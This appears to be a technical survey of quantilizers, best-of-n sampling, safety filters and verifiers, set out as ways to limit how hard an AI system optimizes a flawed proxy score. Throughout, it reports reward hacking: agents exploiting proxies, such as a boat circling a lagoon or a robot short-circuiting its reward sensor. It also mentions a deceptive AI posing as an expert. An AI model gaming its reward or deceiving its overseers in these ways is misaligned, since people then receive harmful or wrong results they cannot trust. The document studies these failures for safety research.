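If there is a limit on losses, a maximizer can fall short of its score by at most that limit, and an imitator by at most the average loss in the base distribution. In the worst case, anything in between gets a weighted average of these two results, so it can't beat the better one.

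If both benefits and losses can be any size, every rule except pure imitation loses its guarantee. Any other rule must pick some plan A more often than the base distribution does, and some plan B less often. Suppose each has a base probability of 1%, A has a hidden loss of 1,000, and B has a hidden benefit of 1,000. In the base distribution, the loss and benefit cancel out. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that keeps A and discards B picks A 10% of the time, for an expected loss of 100. If the hidden loss and benefit were each a billion, they would still cancel out in the base distribution, but the quantilizer's expected loss would be 100 million.

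Surgeons regularly save lives and occasionally end them, so their decisions can look fine on average even when individual ones do great good or great harm. A system that copied surgeons but favoured short operations might keep many of the fatal decisions and drop many of the life-saving ones. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

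Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy score that a maximizer could exploit. In one, a car has to get over a hill, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right, so a maximizer can sit on the right-hand hill without reaching the finish. In another, a one-legged robot has to hop forward, but the proxy measures how far it leans. The third is a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned to copy the best-scoring part of a set of human attempts, which ranged in size from 380 games of pinball to 3,835 attempts at hopping.

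The quantilizers beat the maximizers on all three tasks, measured by what the designer wanted. They beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, where copying the top 1% of attempts worked much better than copying all of them. On the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation. Only pinball met the conditions of Taylor's theorem. The theorem's guarantee limits how bad the worst case can be, so a quantilizer can satisfy it without being the best method for a particular task. Also, a learned copy of the best attempts only approximates a quantilizer.

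### When some rewards are wrong

Suppose a cleaning robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents in this situation, which learn from rewards between 0 and 1 but observe the wrong reward in a small fraction f of states. The paper's quantilizer explores every state, then picks one uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least a threshold δ and stays there.

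They assume that good states are plentiful, with at least a fraction 1 − δ of states at or above any threshold δ. Even if every corrupt state is on the list and is really worth nothing, the chance of picking one is at most f/(1 − δ). The other states on the list are worth at least δ, so the expected true reward is at least

δ · (1 − f/(1 − δ))

This is highest when δ = 1 − √f, which gives (1 − √f)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.97, and the agent falls short of the maximum reward by no more than about 0.06 per step. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximizes the observed reward can miss nearly all of the true reward.

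The list a quantilizer draws from must consist of different sources of reward. Everitt and colleagues give an example with one honest state worth almost 1 and one corrupt state that appears to be worth exactly 1. Only one action leads to the honest state and many lead to the corrupt one, so an agent that makes a soft choice among actions nearly always ends up in the corrupt state. A quantilizer that draws from the two states picks each half the time. If it drew from high-scoring courses of action instead, it would have the same problem as the soft choice, because most of them could be different routes to the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues solve this with a more general design in which the candidate courses of action must get their rewards from separate sets of states, but they consider that design unsuitable for practical use.

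They also ran the simpler agents in a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile appeared to give a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. One, two or four goal tiles gave 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The table shows the average true reward. Its last row is for an ideal agent that picks at random among the corrupt tile and the goal tiles and then stays there.

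| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best-looking action 90% of the time | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Soft choice among actions | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Ideal random pick | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

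With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizers came fairly close to the ideal. Their results varied a lot from run to run, as expected, because an agent that picks one tile and stays there gets either almost everything or nothing. With one goal tile, the higher thresholds did badly. All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so in theory they select the same tiles, and the differences must come from how the agents learned. The grid also violates the theorem's assumption that good states are plentiful, because most of its tiles give a reward of only 0.1.

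Real tasks might be easier for quantilizers. Everitt and colleagues discuss a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so they speculate that an agent willing to give up about 20% of its score could choose among a large range of winning strategies.

### The price of a small q

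The simplest way to build a quantilizer is to sample from the base distribution many times and keep the better samples. Keeping the top fraction q takes about 1/q samples for each one kept and gives log₂(1/q) bits of selection, where each bit halves the set of remaining plans. A thousand samples give about 10 bits, and a million give about 20. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, doubts that this can compete with training a larger model for longer.

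Jermyn also argues that extra power always comes with extra danger. A language model asked for a good person's plan might describe what a capable biologist would do. As the system samples more plans and keeps a smaller share of them, it may find that biologist's best idea, the work of a biologist better than any alive, or the output of a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. All of these are rare in the base distribution, and selecting for impressive plans makes all of them more common.

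One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that search for plans from scratch, not safer than the model they sample from. The commenter suggested that designers might reduce the computation by training a second model on the selected outputs, but was more worried that the base distribution might be unsafe. How small q has to be also depends on the base distribution. Random strings of characters almost never form a working program, so a quantilizer that sampled from them would need a tiny q. Competent programmers' drafts work often enough that keeping the top tenth may suffice.

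*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, expects a significant loss of performance because a quantilizer restricts planning everywhere, including where strong optimization would be harmless. It does not expect the method's benefits to outweigh its drawbacks. The *Quantilization* entry on LessWrong, an online forum where researchers discuss AI safety, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems too pessimistic for moderate values of q, since anyone with a language model and a scoring program can draw a hundred answers and pick one of the top ten at random. The guarantee would still depend on how harmful the model's ordinary answers are.

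### Is a quantilizer a maximizer in disguise?

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is roughly equivalent to a maximizer limited to strategies that take few bits to describe. They assume a base distribution of random strategies, in which a strategy that takes n bits to describe has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. The best n-bit strategy is then probable enough to fill the top 2⁻ⁿ of the distribution, unless better strategies fill it first. So a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ does at least about as well as a maximizer limited to n bits.

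The argument also works in the other direction. Suppose a fixed program generates a long list of random strategies. About one in 2ⁿ of them will be in the top 2⁻ⁿ fraction, so the first good one should appear within roughly the first 2ⁿ entries. Its position on the list takes about n bits to write down, so a maximizer allowed slightly more than n bits of output can specify it. Critics conclude that quantilizing is no better than restricting a dangerous system to short outputs, which safety researchers had already found unsatisfactory.

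The two systems are equivalent in how well they score, but their hidden harms can still differ, because the maximizer returns one particular strategy every time, while a quantilizer keeps each plan's probability within the cap. The base distribution also changes what the equivalence means. A quantilizer that keeps the top quarter of human plans has only two bits of selection, which it uses to choose between things that people do anyway. With random strategies as the base, the objection is much stronger, since a useful q would be tiny and 1/q would be enormous.

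### Successors and repeated draws

A quantilizer might also hand its task to a system that doesn't quantilize. Demski and Garrabrant note that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds a new agent. MIRI's partial answer is that delegating to a maximizer may be very unlikely under the base distribution. If a human would do so once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 10,000. This helps less if the base distribution comes from software engineers, who often write programs that maximize things.

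Taylor's guarantee also covers only a single draw, and MIRI notes that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. For example, suppose a system types digits on a vault's keypad and its score goes up for every correct digit. Someone typing at random would enter the six-digit code once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that keeps the top 10% at each keystroke keeps only the correct digit out of ten, so it opens the vault every time. Each correct digit becomes only 10 times as likely, but these increases multiply over six keystrokes and make the whole code a million times as likely.

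If each keystroke caused its own separate harm, the total would still be at most 10 times the base level. Harms that depend on a combination of choices can exceed that limit. To prevent this, the designer can treat the entire sequence as one plan and draw from the top 10% of sequences. The system then enters the code at most once in 100,000 attempts. But a quantilizer that plans a day of 1,000 decisions this way has about 3.3 bits of selection for all of them together.

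## Best-of-n sampling: taking the highest score

Best-of-n sampling takes the highest-scoring plan from a limited pool, whereas a quantilizer picks at random from the better plans. Developers use it widely to improve the answers of language models. The model writes n independent answers to the same prompt, a second program scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The second program is usually a *reward model*, a language model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The method needs only the first model's answers, so a company can apply it to a model it rents.

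With n = 1 there is no selection at all. As n grows, the choice approaches the highest-scoring answer that the model can produce.

### How hard n samples select

Suppose we rank all the model's possible answers by score, and let u be the fraction of the base distribution that scores lower than a given answer. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n samples lands below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is

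p(u) = n · uⁿ⁻¹

Averaging the logarithm of this density over the system's choices gives the KL divergence from the base distribution:

D = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000, the divergence is 5.9 nats, one nat less than for a quantilizer that keeps the top thousandth. The formula assumes that the samples are independent and that ties are negligible. If the model often repeats itself, the true divergence is smaller, and it is zero if the model always gives the same answer.

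Best-of-n can return an answer only if it is among the n samples, so the chance of returning any given answer is at most n times the chance of getting it in one sample. The expected hidden cost is therefore at most n times that of a single sample, whatever score is used. A quantilizer with q = 1/n gives the same guarantee.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, give the exact factor when no two answers have the same score. If a fraction F of the base distribution scores no higher than the answer, and a fraction G scores strictly lower, the answer becomes

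Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²·G + … + Gⁿ⁻¹

times as likely. Each of the n terms is at most 1, and the sum comes close to n only for answers near the very top.

At the same cap, best-of-n favors high scores slightly less strongly than a quantilizer does. The best of ten samples falls outside the top tenth of the base distribution about 35% of the time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always draws from that tenth. But anyone with more computing time can raise n, and experimenters have used values as high as 60,000.

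### Adding a safety filter

Suppose a system collects n independent plans that pass a filter and takes the one with the highest score. If a fraction s of all plans pass, the filter alone makes each passing plan 1/s times as likely as it was before filtering. Taking the best of n multiplies this by at most n, so a passing plan becomes at most n/s times as likely overall. With a pass rate of 10% and n = 100, that limit is 1,000 times.

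The order of the steps matters. If the system draws n candidates first and then filters them, the factor is at most n, however strict the filter, because the chosen plan must be one of those n. But sometimes no candidate passes. With a pass rate of 1% and 100 candidates, this happens 37% of the time. If the system then draws more candidates until one passes, the tighter limit no longer applies.

If n has no cap, a system that keeps sampling will eventually generate every plan that has any chance of appearing, and it will select the highest-scoring plan in the whole passing set.

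A larger pool of passing plans is more likely to contain a false pass, a plan the filter should have rejected. If one passing plan in 1,000 is a false pass, a pool of 10 contains one about 1% of the time. A pool of 1,000 contains at least one 63% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), and a pool of 5,000 almost always does. If false passes get the highest scores, the system picks one whenever the pool contains one, but if they score no differently from other plans, it picks one only 0.1% of the time, whatever the size of the pool.

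Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this combination on a simulated robot arm in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. At each step, a model proposed several short movements and a physics simulator predicted what each would do. The researchers had deliberately added errors to the simulator, such as about 10 centimetres of noise in object positions. They then filtered the saved candidates, keeping only the movements that the simulator predicted to be safe, and chose the one with the highest task score.

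This rule chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when there were 5 candidates per decision, and in 161 when there were 75 candidates from the same situations. Some of the increase may come from situations in which none of the first five candidates passed, because the count excludes those. But an increase is also what one would expect if the filter's mistakes tend to score well.

More candidates did not make the robot less safe overall. In their main experiment, Khattar and colleagues added the safety and task scores instead of filtering. They ran 60 tasks with three kinds of simulator error. Going from 1 candidate to 75 reduced the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator the share fell to 4.5%, so the errors prevented most of the possible improvement. Some tasks got much worse. When the robot had to place a banana, violations rose from 40% of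 runs with 5 candidates to 80% with 50, although each figure comes from only ten runs.

### Quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of how answer quality changes as n grows. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers with a small model and checked their quality with the large one.

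The small model's score kept rising with n, while the large model's score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the true gain with

R = d · (α − β·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the small reward model. They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

According to the formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If the peak comes at n = 10, the whole gain is lost by about n = 740.

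Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger answering model gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

Ordinary noise alone cannot explain the fall in the true score. If the small model's score were the true score plus independent noise, and both the true score and the noise followed bell curves, selecting harder would still raise the true score, though by less than it raised the small model's score. Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors must have some other distribution or that another form of Goodhart's law was at work. They also warned against using KL divergence to compare methods. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model to produce high-scoring answers, moved much further from the original model than best-of-n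 did for a similar gain.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) used a reward model with 8 billion parameters to choose among answers to difficult multiple-choice questions. As the number of samples increased to 48, the reward kept rising while accuracy declined.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with values of n up to 8,192 and a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the humans. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and found the best n for each resulting reward model. The true gain at the best n grew roughly as √(log M). Squaring the number of comparisons increases √(log M) by only about 41%. For the smallest reward models, log M fitted the results almost as well, but M and √M fitted badly.

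Aouad and colleagues also derived the square-root law from a simplified model of choosing among normally distributed rewards. In that model, the KL divergence worth allowing grows as the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. For best-of-n, n can therefore grow roughly in proportion to the data. More data makes it safer to use a larger n, but the extra benefit soon becomes small.

### Can quality turn more than once?

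Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tried to prove that these curves have a simple shape. They start with the true reward r(u) of answers at each rank u on the proxy score. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then

f(n) = ∫ r(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

In the paper's simplest example, the true reward r(u) of an answer at proxy-score quantile u is proportional to u¹²(1 − u). It rises with the proxy score until the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the top. If the best possible answer has a true reward of 1, a single sample averages 0.19. Taking the highest-scoring of 12 or 13 samples raises the average to its peak of 0.68, but the average falls to 0.27 with 100 samples and 0.03 with 1,000. Beyond 156 samples, the average is lower than for a single sample.

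Their theorem states that, as n grows, the expected true reward either always moves in one direction or turns exactly once. This allows four patterns:

- Quality improves throughout.
- Quality improves and then declines, which they call *reward hacking*.
- Quality declines and then improves, which they call *reward grokking*.
- Quality declines from the start.

The theorem as printed is too broad because it covers any bounded true reward. Suppose answers are worth 1 if they rank between the 70th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is 0.20 for one sample, 0.43 for 5, 0.05 for 50 and 0.63 for 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The conclusion holds when r(u) changes direction at most once, as in the paper's example.

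This matters for safety because a second turn can occur at a larger n than any tested. If we swap the good and bad answers in the counterexample, the expected reward is 0.80, 0.57, 0.95 and 0.37 at the same four values of n. A designer who tested up to n = 50 would see a dip followed by a strong recovery, and would have no warning of the drop at n = 1,000.

### Softer choices from the same samples

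*Soft best-of-n* also draws n answers, but makes a soft choice among them with inverse temperature λ. At λ = 0, this is the same as drawing a single sample. Unlike a soft choice from the whole base distribution, soft best-of-n keeps the cap of n, because the chosen answer must be among the n samples.

Khalaf and colleagues add a method called *Best-of-Poisson*, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and takes the highest-scoring of that many samples. The result is very close to a soft choice from the whole base distribution, which is normally impractical to compute for a language model. When the proxy scores are spread evenly, the method's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of that of a soft choice with the same average score. Designers set only μ, whereas soft best-of-n needs both n and λ.

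To find the right setting, their program *HedgeTune* takes a set of answers with both proxy scores and true rewards. It ranks the answers by proxy score, estimates how the expected true reward changes with the setting, and looks for the point where it stops rising. For ordinary best-of-n, that is the n that solves

∫ r(u) · (1 + n · log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one post, then reversed the proxy's ranking of the top few per cent. Even when only the top 5% were reversed, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% from around 50 samples onwards.

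Another, more realistic experiment used small reward models that had learned from a larger one, with 800 prompts and 12,600 answers to each. Where quality rose and then fell, a suitable λ let soft best-of-n reach the peak without the later decline. In some runs the proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, so the best setting was λ = 0, which means no selection.

The gains were smaller on Khattar and colleagues' robot. With 75 candidates, the best soft setting reduced the share of runs with a violation from 7.8% to 5.2% when the simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, and from 9.5% to 7.2% when it responded too strongly. With noisy object positions, the share fell from 9.8% to 8.2%. Each of these results used a different setting, and the sharpest was eight times as sharp as the softest. When the arm responded too weakly or too strongly, very soft settings lost most of the benefit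 of having 75 candidates.

### A cap that stays fixed as n grows

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how bad best-of-n can get. They measure its *regret*, which is how far its expected true reward falls short of that of a better way of answering. The reward model's error, ε², is the average squared difference between its score and the true reward on the base model's ordinary answers. They prove that for any sufficiently large n there are cases in which the regret is at least about

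√(n · ε²)

ignoring logarithmic factors. An average error can hide a large error on rare answers. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε² is 0.0001, so that a typical error is only 0.01. This is consistent with a reward model that is exactly right on all but one answer in 2,500 and overrates that one by 0.5. With 2,500 samples, such an answer turns up 63% of the time, and if it scores just above the others, the system picks it. With 10,000 samples, the same average error allows an overrating of 1, the whole scale.

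More samples also help, because the pool is more likely to contain a very good answer. Huang and colleagues show that choosing n to balance the two effects still gives a worst-case regret of about ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves about ε. Best-of-n can match that method under the stronger assumption that the base model gives every good answer a reasonable probability.

Their alternative, *InferenceTimePessimism*, gives an answer y the weight

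w(y) = max(0, (score(y) − c)/β)

where β sets how cautious the system is, and the cut-off c makes the weights average 1. The system estimates c from n samples. It then goes through the samples and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, stopping at the first one it accepts.

If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β = 0.005, the cut-off is 0.9. The weights rise in a straight line from 0 at the cut-off to 20 at the top score. No answer becomes more than about 20 times as likely, whether the system draws a thousand samples or a million. This is close to a quantilizer, which also discards the lower-scoring answers and puts a fixed cap on the weights of the rest, but here the weights rise gradually above the cut-off.

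For a given β, the guarantee holds for every n above a certain value. If performance starts out above the guaranteed level, it can still drop as n grows, but not below that level.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods with up to 8,192 samples per question. On GSM8K, a set of elementary school mathematics problems, ordinary best-of-n with the weakest of four reward models lowered the answering model's accuracy by 5.6% compared with no selection, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the two strongest reward models, both methods improved accuracy by between 12% and 13%, best-of-n slightly more. The comparison used the best β for the pessimistic method but did not tune n for best-of-n, so it is stronger evidence that the pessimistic method protects against too large an n than that it beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

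### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) still choose the highest-scoring answer, but they first subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from each score. They argue that a reward model is most likely to be wrong about answers unlike those it was trained on.

To measure familiarity, this method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on the answering model's ordinary answers. The network's error should be small for familiar kinds of answers and large for strange ones, so it serves as the penalty. The training needs prompts and sampled answers, but no labels showing which answers are correct.

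The network learned only from answers to GSM8K problems. Yu and colleagues then tested it on GSM8K, harder mathematics and a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test set | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
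| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three sets. On the two harder ones, ignoring the reward model and taking the most familiar answer worked even better. This method still picks the top-ranked answer, but ranking by familiarity led to less damaging errors on these tasks than ranking by the reward model.

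Familiarity may work well partly because ordinary answers follow instructions. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer about laundry first out of 1,000. The answer also ignored the instruction to put the final number after a special mark, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. For a question about hamsters and guinea pigs, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. A preference for answers that follow instructions would be little protection against a harmful answer that looks ordinary.

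The penalty also depends on the network being imperfect. Larger networks predicted the reward model's activity more accurately but gave slightly worse results, apparently because they could predict it for strange answers too.

### What a designer has to know first

A designer cannot use the proxy score to decide when to stop increasing n, because the score keeps rising after true quality has started to fall. Methods for choosing n therefore need some information about true quality, but they differ in how much.

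HedgeTune needs the true reward of every answer it uses for tuning, whereas Schweisthal and colleagues need only one labelled answer per prompt. They draw further answers without labels to estimate where the labelled one ranks, and from that how much more likely best-of-n would make it. They weight each labelled answer accordingly and use a separate prediction of the rewards to reduce noise. Their cautious rule calculates a lower confidence limit on the improvement for each n and picks the n with the highest limit. If no limit is above zero, the rule uses a single sample.

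Large values of n are still hard to judge this way. Best-of-1,000 takes 63% of its choices from the highest-scoring 0.1% of answers, and a set of 1,000 labelled answers contains about one such answer.

InferenceTimePessimism needs no labels to run, but the ideal β depends on the reward model's error and on how well the base model covers good answers, and a designer usually knows neither. Yu and colleagues' network also needs no labels, and their results on GSM8K were similar across a range of fairly strong penalties. But a designer would need some known correct answers to discover that using the reward model made results worse on BigBench-Hard.

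Khattar and colleagues also tried adjusting the balance between the safety and task scores, using a method from *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026). They fitted the balance using the accurate simulator, which a real robot would not have. With 75 candidates, this reduced violations on one group of tasks from 18% of runs to 4%. Across the other tasks, the benefit was small under one kind of simulator error, and the robot became less safe under another.

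This tuning aims at average quality, which a rare disaster may hardly affect. Even so, best-of-n sampling makes a disaster at most n times as likely as it would be without selection, so a designer who knows the original rate can calculate an upper limit on the risk. If one passing plan in 10,000 is a false pass, taking the best of 100 passing plans selects a false pass at most 1% of the time, whatever the score. But to be 95% confident that the original rate is no higher than one in 10,000, a designer would have to check about 30,000 passing plans and find no false passes.

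## Choosing one answer from those a verifier accepts

Programmers often ask a language model for several solutions to a problem, run tests on them and submit one that passes. Researchers call the tests, which act as the filter, a *verifier*. They usually also have a more thorough set of tests or an answer key, so they can count the wrong answers that passed and compare ways of choosing among the accepted answers.

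These verifiers check whether an answer is correct, not whether it is safe. The arithmetic still applies to safety filters, because it depends only on how often good and bad plans pass and how they score, but the measured error rates do not. Most of these experiments also count submitting nothing as a failure, whereas rejecting every plan may be the correct result for a safety filter.

### A ceiling that more attempts cannot raise

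Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the simplest procedure, in which a model keeps writing solutions until one passes. From each model, they collected at least 200 solutions per exercise in HumanEval and 50 in MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises. They then ran the accepted solutions through much larger sets of tests. In one exercise, the program must return the positive numbers in a list. One model's solution also rounded each number down to an integer, but passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

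Taking the first solution that passes amounts to drawing at random from the accepted ones, so this tie-breaker neither favours nor removes false passes. If 20% of a model's accepted solutions to an exercise are wrong, that figure stays at 20% however many attempts the model makes. A weak model therefore cannot match a strong one whose single attempts are right more often than the weak model's *accepted* solutions. Several models fell short of GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, in this way, even with unlimited attempts.

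Extra attempts can also do harm. When the penalty for a false pass was four times the reward for a correct solution, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. Stroebl and colleagues explain this with a calculation based on figures from Llama 3.1 8B. They treat 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of a correct solution, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. They also assume that the tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones.

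| Attempt | Tasks still without an accepted solution | False passes among solutions accepted on this attempt |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 16% |
| Second | 33% | 42% |
| Third | 18% | 58% |
| Fourth | 12% | 62% |

If accepting a wrong solution does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, a third attempt isn't worth making, even when computing is free. If it does ten times as much harm, the first attempt isn't worth making either.

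The false-pass rate on any one task stays the same from attempt to attempt. It rises in the table because the easy tasks drop out early, so a late pass is a sign of a hard task. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in mathematics when human experts rechecked answers that an automatic verifier had accepted. The experts judged 28% wrong on problems where the model needed two attempts, and 49% where it needed five to eight. Two language models also rechecked the answers and found only 24% and 13% wrong in the harder group. A designer has the same reason to look closely at a plan that passed a safety filter only after many others failed.

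### How often a random accepted answer is right

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a random draw among accepted answers. Let p be the chance that a single answer is correct, τ the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then an answer is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and it is accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). With N independent answers to the same question, the chance of submitting a correct one is

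S = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Suppose we put the answers in random order and submit the first one the verifier accepts. The chance that the k-th answer is the first accepted one, and is also correct, is (1 − s)^(k−1) · a. Summing this from k = 1 to N gives the formula.

The first factor, a/s, is the *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. More attempts raise only the second factor, which is at most 1, so the chance of success can never exceed a/s.

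Suppose a model is right 30% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then an attempt is both correct and accepted with probability a = 0.27, and accepted with probability s = 0.34. A single attempt succeeds 27% of the time and ten attempts succeed 78% of the time, but more attempts can't raise the success rate above about 79%. With ten attempts, the chance that the pool contains a correct answer, which researchers call *coverage*, is 97%.

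If the model is right only 1% of the time on hard questions, the ceiling with the same verifier falls to 8%. With 500 attempts, the pool almost certainly contains a correct answer, but the system usually submits one of the roughly 50 wrong answers that passed. To raise the ceiling to 50%, the verifier would have to accept fewer than 1% of wrong answers.

Trials with few attempts can hide this problem. Iyengar proves that false passes lower the success rate by at most N·f compared with a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer, where N is the number of attempts and f is the false-pass rate. With five attempts and a 1% false-pass rate, the loss is at most five percentage points, so the verifier looks almost perfect.

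Putting average figures into the formula is also a mistake. On 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average success rate is 27% per attempt. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. The actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

### When the highest score wins

Best-of-n sampling instead submits the answer with the highest score, which here comes from the verifier. Iyengar shows that, as N grows, success then approaches the precision at the very top of the score range. If correct answers have score density g_c and wrong answers g_w, the precision at a score y is

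p · g_c(y) / (p · g_c(y) + (1 − p) · g_w(y))

This can be higher or lower than a/s, which is an average over all accepted answers.

The earlier verifier accepts 340 of 1,000 typical answers, 270 of them correct and 70 wrong. Suppose it gives these 340 answers only three different scores. The 10 answers with the highest score are 2 correct and 8 wrong, the next 140 are 138 correct and 2 wrong, and the last 190 are 130 correct and 60 wrong. The system breaks ties at random.

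| Number of answers | Pool contains a correct answer | Random draw succeeds | Highest score succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 27% |
| 5 | 83% | 69% | 73% |
| 10 | 97% | 78% | 84% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 79% | 49% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 79% | 20% |

A designer who tested both methods on pools of ten would prefer picking the highest-scoring answer, because pools that small rarely contain an answer from the top group. If all ten top scorers had been correct, the last column would have climbed towards 100%. The earlier work on reward models found a similar rise and fall, but here the make-up of the top group determines the limit exactly.

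### Comparisons on real verifiers

Iyengar's fairest comparison of the two methods uses the same score for both. An AI agent made 22 attempts at each of 492 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests, and a language model estimated the probability that each attempt was correct. Submitting the attempt with the highest estimate beat submitting a random one of those above the best fixed threshold, by 1.8 percentage points with one attempt and 4.4 points with sixteen.

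With one attempt there is nothing to choose between, so the 1.8 points come entirely from the threshold rejecting correct attempts. Some of the 4.4 points probably have the same cause. Sixteen attempts are also too few to reveal a rare kind of wrong answer that scores extremely well.

The other comparison used 100 answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to each question in two sets. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers, gave its highest score to a correct answer 86% to 93% of the time. A random choice among the answers that language-model judges accepted was correct about 81% of the time. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Weaver's top choice was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% when using a single judge. Success on one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to success on another. The methods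 differ in both the score they use and how strongly they select, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the differences in accuracy.

Iyengar recommends using a small labelled trial on the task at hand to choose the method. A program called SPLIT does this by fitting the formulas to the trial, and its choices came within 0.8 points of the best possible in every setting. Every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in one or more settings. SPLIT was less successful at forecasting how well the highest-scoring answer would do. On the software problems, its forecast was about 5 points too high, and replacing the observed extremes of the scores with the tails of a bell curve made it about 7 points too low. The trial contains too few extreme scores to judge an extreme choice well, as is also the case when tuning best-of-n.

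### Voting, and judges who share mistakes

Some systems submit the most common answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) collected 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 128 MATH problems. Going from 100 answers to 10,000 raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, from 82.9% to 98.4%. They also tried selecting an answer by majority vote, by reward model, and by a vote weighted by the reward model. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. In Iyengar's analysis of the same data, the accuracy of majority voting stays near 43%.

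Voting levels off because rare correct answers don't change which answer is most common. If a model gives the right answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, more samples make the wrong answer more likely to get the most votes. A better verifier could still have used the reasoning to identify correct answers. When Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to an easier set of problems, they found that more than 90% of it was sound.

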